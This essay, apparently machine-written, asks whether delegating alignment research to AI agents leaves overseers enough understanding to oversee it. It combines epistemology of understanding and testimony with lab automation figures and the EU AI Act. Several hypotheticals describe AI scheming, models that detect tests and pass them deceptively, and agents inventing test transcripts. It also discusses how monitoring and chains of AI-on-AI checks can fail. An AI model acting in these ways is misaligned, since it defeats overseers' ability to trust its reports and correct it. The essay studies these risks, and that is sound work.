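# Does delegating alignment research to AI preserve the human understanding that oversight requires?

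## What is being delegated and what oversight asks of people

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on telling whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents (AI models that work through a task in many steps, writing code, running it and responding to the results) now do part of it, and the companies that build the most capable models want them to do much more. Managers at those companies, and the regulators and outside reviewers who watch them, must then decide whether to act on safety results that they did not produce and perhaps could not have produced. Philosophers and safety researchers disagree about how much of the work these people must understand to oversee it rather than merely approve it.

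### The work and who does it

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it deceives its users. Someone has to design a test by inventing situations where lying would be advantageous and deciding what counts as a lie. Someone has to write the code, run the model through the situations a few thousand times, and collect the transcripts. Someone then has to interpret the results, since a model that lies in 1% of cases may have a disposition to lie, or some of the prompts may have been badly worded. Finally, someone has to judge, from this test and all the other evidence, whether the model is safe to release.

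In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute call that last judgement an overall safety assessment. They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Writing code for an experiment is crisp because experts agree on what success is and people can verify it, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Researchers who try to make models more capable mostly get crisp feedback, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well these stand-ins indicate what the model would do if released.

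A fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear test of success, is not necessarily a problem. Hardly anyone could define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise one easily. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. They include weighing safety evidence among these.

In the early stage of automation that they describe, agents tune training methods to score well on measures of alignment, build test environments and watch other models' output for misbehaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run an experiment in which automated researchers did the first of these tasks. People choose the targets, decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment and put together the safety assessment. But the agents' work also involves judgement. An agent doing red teaming (trying to provoke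 a model into misbehaving) has to choose which misbehaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present what it found. These small choices shape the evidence people use to make the overall judgement they had meant to keep for themselves.

### One generation assessing the next

A leading plan for going further runs generation by generation. In Bowkis and colleagues' version, one numbers the agents in order of capability: Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. At step N, many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1, and what comes out of their joint work is a probability:

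P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means an AI system's strategic pursuit of a goal it hides from people. The developer wants the estimated probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming to be high and calibrated, so that assessments of 99% are right about 99 times in a hundred. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, but there is no earlier agent to check this. After that, the hope is that each increase in capability is small enough for the current agents to manage, in which case the chain could reach systems far beyond anything people could assess directly.

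The structure resembles a proof by induction, except that each step holds only with some probability. If, for illustration, each assessment had a 98% chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were, ten in a row would all be right about 82% of the time (0.98^10). Bowkis and colleagues add a condition in a footnote that is important here. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must estimate both whether it is scheming and whether anyone will be able to evaluate its research well enough to get a calibrated assessment of the generation after it.

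That condition gets harder to meet as the plan proceeds. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a late stage in which agents invent new research approaches and measures, and increasingly write the safety assessments too, using concepts that grow unfamiliar to people. They are pessimistic about the plan and warn that undetected errors could make an assessment convincing but wrong, even if no agent schemes.

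OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has nonetheless publicly committed to something close to it. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and says that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Help with alignment is one of its stated reasons for building the system. The company also concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people.

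### How far delegation has gone

OpenAI published a second set of figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

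In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This figure measures only activity, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, it found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction as of September. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

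In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tracks how much of its research and development AI performs and how well people oversee the agents doing it. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. It also reported that the system monitoring agents' finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that the 50 or so of these with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. So for most of what agents do, "under human supervision" can mean that another program checks the work and refers it to a person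 if something looks serious enough.

None of these figures separates alignment research from the rest of AI development, so neither 26% nor 46% measures the share of safety work done by AI. They do show that execution has moved to agents much faster than direction has.

It is also hard to find out from outside a company how much AI is speeding up its research. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Members of the public who accept METR's conclusions are therefore taking METR's word for them, without having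 its evidence. That may be perfectly reasonable, and many overseers of automated research could find themselves in the same position.

### What an overseer has to do

In a case that Anthropic describes and The Rundown AI retells, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer still oversees the work in some sense, but the agent now does most of what the job used to involve, leaving the engineer only the approval. "Oversight" covers several acts that can be separated in this way, and they make different mental demands on the overseer.

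To approve a result, a person must believe, with good reason, that it is correct and understand which model and conditions it covers. It is not obvious that they must also know why it is correct. Health ministers approve vaccines without being able to follow the immunology, and few people think this makes them unfit for office.

Rejecting a result can take less understanding than accepting it, since one broken link is enough and an overseer may find it without following the rest. But a person who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar will throw out good work along with bad, so rejection is useful only if the overseer can tell the two apart. METR drew this kind of distinction when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of automating its own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic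 risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To accept some of a report's claims and question others, reviewers have to know which evidence supports which claim.

Diagnosis requires still more, because an overseer who wants to know why a test failed or a model misbehaved needs to see how the parts of the system depend on one another. A list of true statements about the system is not enough. Correction also requires knowing what would happen if the developer changed something, such as whether different training data would remove the fault or only move it. Both seem to require understanding, meaning a grasp of why or how something is so, which a person shows by explaining it, drawing inferences from it and applying it to new cases. Philosophers dispute how understanding differs from knowledge.

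It is harder to say how much understanding directing research requires. It takes a sense of what is still unknown and which of those things would be worth knowing. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in late-stage automation to that of a funding body evaluating the output of a research grant. Funding bodies direct research to some extent, and mostly they could not redo the work they pay for, but they can usually consult other human experts who could.

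The remaining act is answering for the decision. If a released model does harm, people will ask the person who released it for her reasons. "The assessment gave 99%" is a reason, but it shifts the question to whatever produced that figure, and if that was an AI agent, nobody can dismiss or sue it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, hold that decision makers must understand enough to decide well and to be accountable in this way. They point out that a good safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) used to be evidence of understanding in itself, because people had to understand the system to write one. A safety case written by AI may be coherent even if no person understands it.

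### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act already requires that some overseers be able to understand the AI they oversee, but not the overseers who matter most here. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

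"High-risk" is a legal category that covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in already regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III does not list research on AI models, and the Act also exempts much research and testing done before a system reaches the market. Article 14 would therefore not ordinarily apply to a laboratory's use of agents to assess its next model.

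The article also does not bind anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July 2026. The date for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for Annex I products start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the European Commission had proposed new dates for duties including human oversight.

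Article 14 is still useful as a statement of what lawmakers thought an overseer should understand, because it mentions both the AI system's capacities and limitations and the output it produces. An overseer of automated research might understand one but not the other. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. A mathematician could follow such a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it. Conversely, an engineer might know an agent's training and error rates in detail but be unable to follow its argument.

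In mathematics the two failures stay fairly separate, because a proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. But in delegated alignment research, the agent chooses which experiments to run and which transcripts to show, so even a reader who follows every step must base their confidence in the result partly on beliefs about the agent.

### Three overseers

In a hypothetical case, AI agents write a report on a new model and conclude that a certain training method removes deception from it. They trained one copy of the model with the method and one without, and tested both in several thousand situations where lying would be advantageous. The copy trained with the method almost never lied, and readings of its internal activity support the same conclusion. The agents argue that their tests were varied enough, and similar enough to ordinary use, to show that the model has stopped being deceptive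 and has not merely learned to recognise a test.

Three people must each decide whether to release the model. Ana is told the conclusion and that the agents have a good record, but she has none of the evidence. Ben can check parts of the report by rerunning a sample of the tests, confirming the statistics and reading some transcripts, but he cannot follow the argument from the tests to the conclusion. Carla can reconstruct that argument herself, well enough to see why the conclusion holds and what it assumes.

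If the report is right, all three may hold the same true belief with the same confidence. They differ in how well they can respond when something changes. Suppose the developer wants to use the method on a model that is much better at telling tests from ordinary use. Carla can see that the argument depended on the old model being bad at this. Ben can rerun the tests, but he may get the same reassuring results only because the new model recognizes that it is being tested. Ana can only ask the agents what they think. Carla is not necessarily the better overseer in every way, though, because she is slow and a clever bad argument might fool her. If the agents were right 999 times in a thousand about questions like the original one, Ana would have done very well by simply believing them.

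People disagree about who is fit to decide on the release. Some think overseers must understand the results they act on, so the release should wait for Carla. Others think Ana can decide if someone has tested the agents' reliability or an accountable expert vouches for the report. Some expect that Ana and Ben could come to understand what Carla understands if the argument were explained well enough. Still others would let Ben decide because they think people can check a result well enough to act on it without reconstructing the reasons for it.

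## How understanding differs from knowledge, and whether it can be passed on by telling

If the agents' report is right and the agents are as reliable as Ana has heard, most philosophers would say she knows that the training method removed the deception. Carla knows this too, so whatever Carla has that Ana lacks must be more than knowledge of the conclusion. Since the 1990s, a number of epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) have written about this as "understanding". They disagree about what understanding is and whether Ana could gain it just by being told more.

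### Grasping connections

A student who memorises facts from a textbook may know a lot but understand very little, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig would both say that the student doesn't grasp how the facts bear on one another and which of them explain which. For them, understanding a subject means grasping these connections. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing else about the weather, but it is hard to imagine understanding anything in such isolation.

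Zagzebski adds that understanding is transparent to the person who has it. On her view, if understanding means seeing a connection, the connection must be visible to the mind, so nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, objects with the case of a dead refrigerator. Its owner finds it unplugged and thinks he understands why it stopped. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody then pulled the plug for fear of fire. The owner can recite an explanation and feels he has got to the bottom of things, but he doesn't understand. Such mistakes are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who says people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, and are badly wrong. If Zagzebski were right, an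 overseer could tell by introspection whether she understood a safety report, which seems very unlikely.

Kvanvig is stricter about truth, since he holds that understanding requires true beliefs, but he doesn't think it matters how a person acquired them. In his example, a reader picks up an accurate textbook chapter on why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those. Many philosophers would deny that she knows what she has read, because she is right by luck. Kvanvig thinks she still understands why the Comanches were dominant, because understanding depends on how she fits her true beliefs together, and she has done that correctly.

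### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills has made one of the more detailed attempts to replace the metaphor of "grasping". *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) sets out her account, on which a person who understands why p, where q is the reason why p, has the relationship between p and q under her control. That control consists of six abilities.

To apply them to the running case, suppose the agents also explain why their method works. The model's original training rewarded answers that users liked, whether or not they were true, and the new method rewards only answers that agree with a checked record of the facts. Let p be that the retrained copy no longer deceives users, and let q be this change in rewards. Carla understands why p if she can do the following:

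1. **Follow someone else's explanation of why p.** She reads the agents' account and sees how a change in rewards would change what the model says.
2. **Explain why p in her own words.** She can tell the company's board what happened without borrowing the agents' phrases.
3. **Conclude p, or probably p, from q.** If she had heard only about the new rewards, she would have expected less lying.
4. **Draw the parallel conclusion in a similar case.** She hears that the developer has stopped rewarding a coding model for claiming that its programs work, and she expects fewer false claims from it.
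5. **Supply q when she learns that p.** If she hears only that the copy has stopped lying, she can pick out the change in rewards as the explanation, and not some other difference between the two copies.
6. **Supply the parallel explanation in a similar case.** If she hears that the coding model has become honest about its failures, she can work out which change to its rewards was responsible.

Ana might be able to repeat the agents' explanation word for word, which could pass for the second ability in a short meeting. But she couldn't answer if somebody asked about the coding model.

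An overseer has to understand both why the model stopped lying and why the tests show that it did, a complication that does not arise in most of Hills's examples. An engineer may understand the first without the second if she sees exactly how the rewards work but has no idea whether a few thousand test situations are enough. The six abilities carry over fairly well if q stands for the evidence for p instead of its cause, and someone deciding whether to release the model needs them in that form at least as much as in the causal one.

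### Useful falsehoods

Hills holds that nobody can understand why p if p is false. Catherine Elgin thinks that requiring truth is too strict when a person understands a whole subject. In her view, a person understands a subject through a fairly comprehensive and coherent body of commitments, which are things the person accepts and is ready to reason from. Some of these may be false, even central ones. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, though she is wrong, strictly speaking, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Copernicus understood the planets better than Ptolemy did, even though he wrongly believed that the earth goes round the sun in a circle.

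This seems right about the child and about Copernicus, but it is not obvious where to stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presses the worry that a perfectly coherent delusion would count as understanding if truth mattered too little. Duncan Pritchard has offered a way to keep much of Elgin's point without this result. Physicists who use the ideal gas law know that no gas quite fits it. They accept the law as a simplification, reason with it, and need not hold any false belief. A physicist who took the law for literal fact would understand gases less well than her colleagues. (Pritchard's reply does not help so much with the child, who presumably does believe what she says about apes. There it may be enough to say that she understands a little.)

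Any safety report short enough to read will simplify. The agents may write that their method "removes deception" when it has only made certain kinds of false statement much rarer. An overseer who knows that the phrase is shorthand, and roughly where it stops being accurate, could well understand the result better than one who tries to remember every qualification. Zagzebski similarly says that, for most purposes, people understand falling bodies better if they ignore the pull of everything except the earth. But an overseer who takes "removes deception" literally will rely on the method against kinds of deception that nobody tested.

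### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Philosophers of science have mostly assumed that to understand is just to know more. Peter Lipton called understanding knowledge of causes. Grimm defends this assumption against Zagzebski and Kvanvig by trying to show that whenever someone lacks knowledge, they lack understanding too. The refrigerator example shows that understanding, like knowledge, requires truth. To argue that luck also undermines both, Grimm imagines that Albert has unknowingly drunk a hallucinogen. Albert "sees" his dog bump the table and a vase crash, and by coincidence this is what is happening in front of him. He has the right cause, but he could just as easily have hallucinated a cat, and Grimm thinks Albert clearly doesn't understand why the vase fell.

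Whether a reader gains understanding from the Comanche textbook depends on where its contents came from. If the author made them up and was right by luck, then the author doesn't understand why the Comanches were dominant, and it is hard to see how a reader could. If the author was a careful expert and the bad books were merely nearby, the reader may well understand, but people are then also inclined to say that she knows. Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random, and only one of the books gives the right capital of Austria. Hawthorne finds that people asked which child knows the capital choose the one whose book said "Vienna". Hills and Pritchard disagree, and think that a person can understand something even when unreliable sources nearby prevent her from knowing it.

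The case of a bad source matters more for oversight. Suppose the agents ran too few tests and invented the missing transcripts, which by luck match what real tests would have shown. Carla works through the report, and every connection she draws is correct. Kvanvig would have to say that she understands why the conclusion holds. Grimm would say that she understands how the parts of the agents' story fit together but doesn't understand the model. An overseer should surely prefer Grimm's verdict. Uncomfortably, though, it makes Carla's understanding depend on the agents' honesty, much as Ana's knowledge does.

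On the grasping itself, Grimm concedes a lot to the other side. All the gauges in his Volkswagen are dead, and his mechanic tells him that the cause is a bad ignition switch. He now has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but no idea how a switch could do that. More explanations will not help if he merely accepts them. He needs to be able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, a requirement based on a proposal by James Woodward.

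Grimm nonetheless thinks this ability can be part of a belief. A pupil may believe that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher said so, or because she sees that it must be true. Both beliefs are knowledge, and the second already contains something like grasping. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan think understanding is even less special, because ordinary knowledge also requires abilities. For example, a driver knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green.

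Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also ties understanding to knowledge, defining moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. She considers Hills's emphasis on giving and following explanations too narrow, partly because it cannot account for what people learn from first-hand experience. According to *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, Sliwa counts even a gut feeling that something is wrong as understanding. If that holds outside ethics, an experienced red-teamer who can reliably tell that something is wrong with a transcript but can't say why understands something about the model that Hills's list leaves out. Her hunch would be a good reason to delay a release, but it would be much less useful to someone who had to justify going ahead.

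Overseers can leave the classification open, because Hills and Grimm agree that the driver, who merely believes his mechanic, lacks something important. Ana is in the same position as the driver.

### The argument that telling is not enough

Several philosophers conclude that nobody can give Ana what she lacks just by telling her. Put together, the reasons that Zagzebski, Hills and the scholar of ancient philosophy Myles Burnyeat give come to roughly this:

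1. A hearer can come to know something by believing a reliable speaker who says it.
2. To understand why something is so, a person must grasp how it depends on the reasons for it.
3. That grasp consists in seeing the connection for oneself, or in having abilities like Hills's six.
4. Believing what a speaker says, however reliable the speaker, does not give the hearer that insight or those abilities.
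5. So a speaker can give a hearer knowledge by telling, but cannot give understanding.

Burnyeat supports the fourth premise with the example of a schoolboy who accepts that certain propositions prove a theorem but cannot see how they prove it. Hills points out that hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook. Zagzebski allows that a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which understanding arises, but the student still has to reach that understanding themselves.

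Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, tests whether an expert can pass on understanding by telling, as seems possible with knowledge. She considers the principle that if an expert understands a subject, a hearer who believes everything the expert says about it, and has no reason to doubt it, thereby understands it too. The matching principle for knowledge is plausible enough that philosophers have had to invent odd counterexamples, such as a man so infatuated with his neighbour that he would believe her whatever the evidence. Ordinary lectures provide counterexamples to the principle for understanding. Gordon trusted her lecturer completely about Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, but understood it only after she went home and drew several diagrams.

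This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares knowledge of easy facts with understanding of hard subjects. In *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, Grimm (2019) complains that philosophers have relied on too few examples. If someone asks why you are late and you answer "Traffic," they understand why after hearing one word. Knowledge, meanwhile, can be hard to pass on. A linguist may know that phonemes can take variant allophones and say so to a friend who has never met either term, but the friend does not come to know it. Grimm concludes that no speaker ever hands over knowledge or understanding ready-made. The hearer always has to assemble some of it herself, and how hard that is depends on what she already knows and understands.

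The fact that each person has to grasp things for herself does little to show that understanding can't be passed on by telling. Each person also has to do her own believing, as Allan Hazlett has pointed out, and nobody concludes from this that speakers can't pass on knowledge.

A defender of the argument could reply that "traffic" passes on almost nothing, because the hearer already understood how traffic makes people late. Grimm agrees that the hearer already understood this, but answers that passing on a little understanding still counts, just as giving someone a mild case of flu is still giving them flu. Boyd builds a theory on the same observation. Some understanding is easy for a particular hearer, given her background, and she grasps the connection as she takes in the words. In Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Sascha already thinks it wrong to eat intelligent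 animals, and can say why. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that cuttlefish are really smart, and he understands at once why he shouldn't eat them. Boyd's conditions are that the speaker gives the claim together with a reason for it, that the hearer already grasps the reasons for some closely related claim, and that the hearer takes the speaker to be trustworthy.

Boyd argues that the sister's remark justifies what Sascha believes and doesn't merely set off his understanding, as a bump on the head might. If Sascha stopped trusting his sister about animals, he would lose the belief about cuttlefish and his understanding with it.

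If a colleague warned Carla that the next model can detect when it is being tested, she would gain understanding in the same way, because she already knows what the agents' argument assumed.

So premise 4 is false as a general claim, and the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. It still supports a serious claim about unprepared hearers. Boyd admits that "closely related" has grey areas, and that a child who grasps why she shouldn't hit her sister may be no nearer to understanding why she shouldn't lie to her brother. If AI agents begin to do alignment research using concepts that are new to people, even Carla may lack the closely related understanding she would need to understand what they tell her.

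Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, is more interested in why some tellings work and others fail. She describes everything a person accepts as a web, and says the person understands a fact when it fits into that web. A fact can fail to fit because nothing in the web would have led the person to expect it, because it contradicts something there, or because it is in the web but unconnected to the rest. Each problem calls for different help. Someone who believes that Louis XVI had absolute power may learn that he was beheaded after a regular trial and be more puzzled than before, since an absolute monarch is not subject to trial. The explanation is true, but it replaces one thing they didn't understand with another. They need someone to tell them which of their beliefs to give up.

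Malfatti also discusses a story in which an angel tells Newton that gravity is an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton believes the angel, but he lacks the concepts and mathematics to do anything with the claim. An overseer who receives a correct report from a much more capable agent might be in a similar position.

AI agents may not need to understand what they write in order to help people understand it. Gordon discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a devout schoolteacher who believes in creation but teaches evolution accurately because she thinks the evidence requires it. Her pupils can learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it herself. Gordon thinks a modified version of the case similarly challenges the idea that only people who understand something can help others understand it. The teacher's lesson is based on sound science,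 whereas Grimm's 2006 paper describes a history book about the Comanches that lightning creates by chance out of swamp mud. Grimm denies that its readers could understand anything about the real Comanches from it, even if every sentence were true. By that standard, AI-written research can help people understand if the evidence behind it is sound, whether or not the AI understands it.

### Degrees of understanding

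Some of these disagreements become less sharp if understanding comes in degrees. A reviewer suggested to Grimm that the driver with the dead gauges understands at least that they would have worked if the switch had not been faulty, and Grimm was sympathetic. Ana likewise understands a little if she has heard that the method made the difference, because she can infer that the model would still be lying without it.

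People can understand a subject better by seeing more connections, being able to predict the effects of a wider range of changes, or having fewer false beliefs. According to Kvanvig, a false belief can destroy understanding if it is central to the subject, but only detracts from it if it is peripheral. Carla could misremember how many situations the agents tested and still understand their result almost as well. But if she were wrong about whether the old model could recognise a test, she would have misunderstood the argument.

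How much understanding is enough may also depend on the setting. Riaz, who argues that moral understanding is a kind of moral knowledge, discusses Mr Knightley in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who sees that Emma has acted wrongly. Among moral philosophers, he would have to know why the facts he points to make her action wrong, but the standard is lower at a picnic. Similarly, an overseer might understand a result well enough to approve a small trial but not well enough to extend it to a new model.

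### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Teams usually carry out safety assessments. One member of a team might understand the statistics in the agents' report, another the readings of the model's internal activity, and a third the design of the tests, while nobody understands all three. Would the team then understand the report? John Hardwig raised a similar question about knowledge, using the example of physics experiments too large for one physicist to carry out.

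Zagzebski holds that a person's own mind has to do the work of understanding, which suggests that a team does not understand, since it has no mind of its own. But if understanding is a set of abilities, as it is on Hills's account, a team may well have it. A team can explain a result, draw conclusions from it and apply it to new cases, and there is no obvious reason why one member must be able to do all three.

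But the parts have to work together. Suppose somebody asks what would change if the next model could recognise tests. The test designer sees that the tests would lose much of their value. The statistician's margin of error would stay the same, and the team will go on quoting her figure unless the designer tells her and she realises that it no longer measures honesty in ordinary use. So at least one member, or a few who talk to one another, must see how the parts depend on each other. It seems that a team can understand a result in more detail than any member does, but if nobody grasps how the parts fit, the team is more like the owner of Grimm's corkscrew in pieces.

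The ability view has the awkward consequence that Ana and the AI agents may count as understanding something because together they can do all six things on Hills's list, even if Ana contributes none of them. If the question is whether human understanding survives delegation, only the abilities of the people on the team should count.

### What an overseer can get from reading

Suppose an overseer has read a correct report by AI agents, based on sound evidence. Kvanvig would say she understands it if she has put its contents together properly. Grimm would also want her to be able to say what would change if the facts were different. Elgin would say she should be able to use the result in further inquiry and know where its simplifications stop helping. Malfatti would expect the same report to help one reader understand more than another, because they start with different webs of belief. If Sliwa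 is right about experience, some of what an overseer needs may come only from having watched models misbehave.

Reading can give an overseer some of the abilities on Hills's list. She can learn to follow the agents' explanation and, with some effort, to put it in her own words. She can also learn to infer the result from its cause, since the report draws that inference for her. Learning to handle similar cases by reading is harder. To say whether the method would work on a coding model, she has to decide which features of the original case mattered, a choice the agents made for her the first time. She also has to find explanations herself, among several that look plausible. People generally get better at this by trying it on many cases and finding out when they were wrong.

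A novice cook can make a passable chicken tikka masala from a recipe without having practised, as Grimm could object, and an overseer could probably learn from a page of instructions how to rerun a sample of the tests, as Ben does. Such instructions work because someone has already worked out the steps, which nobody has done for finding out why a new model passes the tests and still lies to its users.

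What a reader gains from a report therefore depends on the skill they already have. Boyd notes that a pitcher who can already throw a curveball may come to understand how to throw a slider from new information alone, since he has the skill to apply it. Similarly, a researcher who has spent years designing tests and seeing them fail might gain all six abilities from one careful reading. An official who has never designed a test would probably only be able to follow the agents' explanation and repeat it to a minister. Before she could judge whether the explanation held for the next model, she would need practice on cases where someone could tell her that she had got it wrong.

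## The view that people must understand the results they act on

Suppose an oracle answers every question correctly but never explains why its answers are correct. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, or a computer-checkable proof of an old conjecture, and people may be unable to work out why either is right. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) think people should use the oracle's answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, and nobody could continue the research if the oracle stopped answering. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that this world would have plenty of knowledge but would still lack something that science exists to provide.

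They assume throughout that AI does the main work of science better than people, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort. This makes their case harder to argue, but it also means the case will hold up longer, since an argument based on today's errors weakens as models improve. The assumption covers only competence, and they leave open whether the AI shares human values.

### What people would have to keep

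Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, pursued to serve human ends and values. They define understanding along three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the result and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's continued ability to do such work without depending entirely on a particular AI system.

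Carla comprehends the agents' report on honesty training if she can explain it. She can assess it critically if she would notice that it depends on the old model being bad at spotting tests, and would be willing to reject it for that reason. Capability retention depends on whether someone else could replace her, and whether that person could manage if the developer's agents were unavailable or under suspicion. Heidari and Mohseni think people will often still be able to comprehend what AI finds, but expect over-reliance to weaken the other two abilities more easily.

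Since the understanding is collective, no single person needs all of it. It must be spread among human members of the community, who together can check and contest the result and who pass that ability on to new members. The official who signs the release need not understand the result as Carla does, as long as some people do and can make themselves heard. This view is much more plausible than a rule that everyone must understand whatever they act on, because that rule would prevent most people from taking aspirin.

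### Why it matters, and why it matters more in alignment

Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. They also argue that a community needs understanding to anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the systems it relies on. Finally, they appeal to collective self-determination, arguing that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that they cannot contest or correct what they do not understand.

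These reasons concern science in general, and some apply to alignment research better than others. The intrinsic reason is much weaker there, because most people would happily give up understanding why a model was safe if they could be sure that it was. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, in their part of *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), insist that "We cannot cede understanding to artificial systems", but they are talking about basic science. Much alignment research is engineering, and they allow that from an engineering standpoint it might be fine for AI to understand things in ways that people cannot.

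The argument from self-determination applies better to alignment research, because releasing a powerful model affects many people who had no part in building it. In *After science*, Evans and Duede observe that human control of nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it. A developer who can train a model to behave well in tests without knowing why the training works has, or appears to have, this kind of control over the model.

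The instrumental reason matters most for alignment. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI that has been right so far may still go wrong in an unfamiliar field, and that it may not be pursuing human ends. Checking for either problem requires a method that does not rely entirely on that AI. This is a lesser concern for a chemist who asks an AI for a better catalyst, because she can test the catalyst. An alignment researcher who delegates to AI is relying on an AI system to investigate whether AI systems are reliable and share human aims.

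### The regress of checks

The difficulty can be set out as a regress, using the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe:

1. Agent N reports that Agent N+1 is safe to release.
2. An overseer who does not understand the report should accept it only if she has reason to think that Agent N is good at such assessments and is not misleading her.
3. Her reason for thinking so comes from some check on Agent N.
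4. If another AI carried out that check, she needs the same two assurances about that AI.
5. So the checks go on without end, or lead back to an AI whose reliability was already in question, or stop at something she has reason to accept without relying on an AI's word.

Philosophers have an older version of this problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, ancient sceptics argued that to know a source is reliable, one must know that some of what it delivers is true, which takes another source whose reliability must also be established. Because the number of sources is finite, some source must eventually be used to establish its own reliability. Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. In a modern example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne tests her car's fuel gauge by looking at it repeatedly. Each time it reads "full",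 she concludes from the gauge that the tank is full and notes that gauge and tank agree. She ends up convinced that the gauge is accurate. An overseer who marks the agents' work against an answer key written by the same agents is likewise using a source to confirm its own reliability.

Some circular reasoning is better than Roxanne's. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends judging a witness by a rich body of his own testimony, as long as one does it critically. An overseer could put overlapping questions to many copies of an agent and look for contradictions. This would expose a careless agent, but it would be much less effective against one that was wrong in the same way every time or was deceiving her competently. Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about eyesight. Random errors would reveal themselves by producing many inconsistent beliefs, but systematic errors might not.

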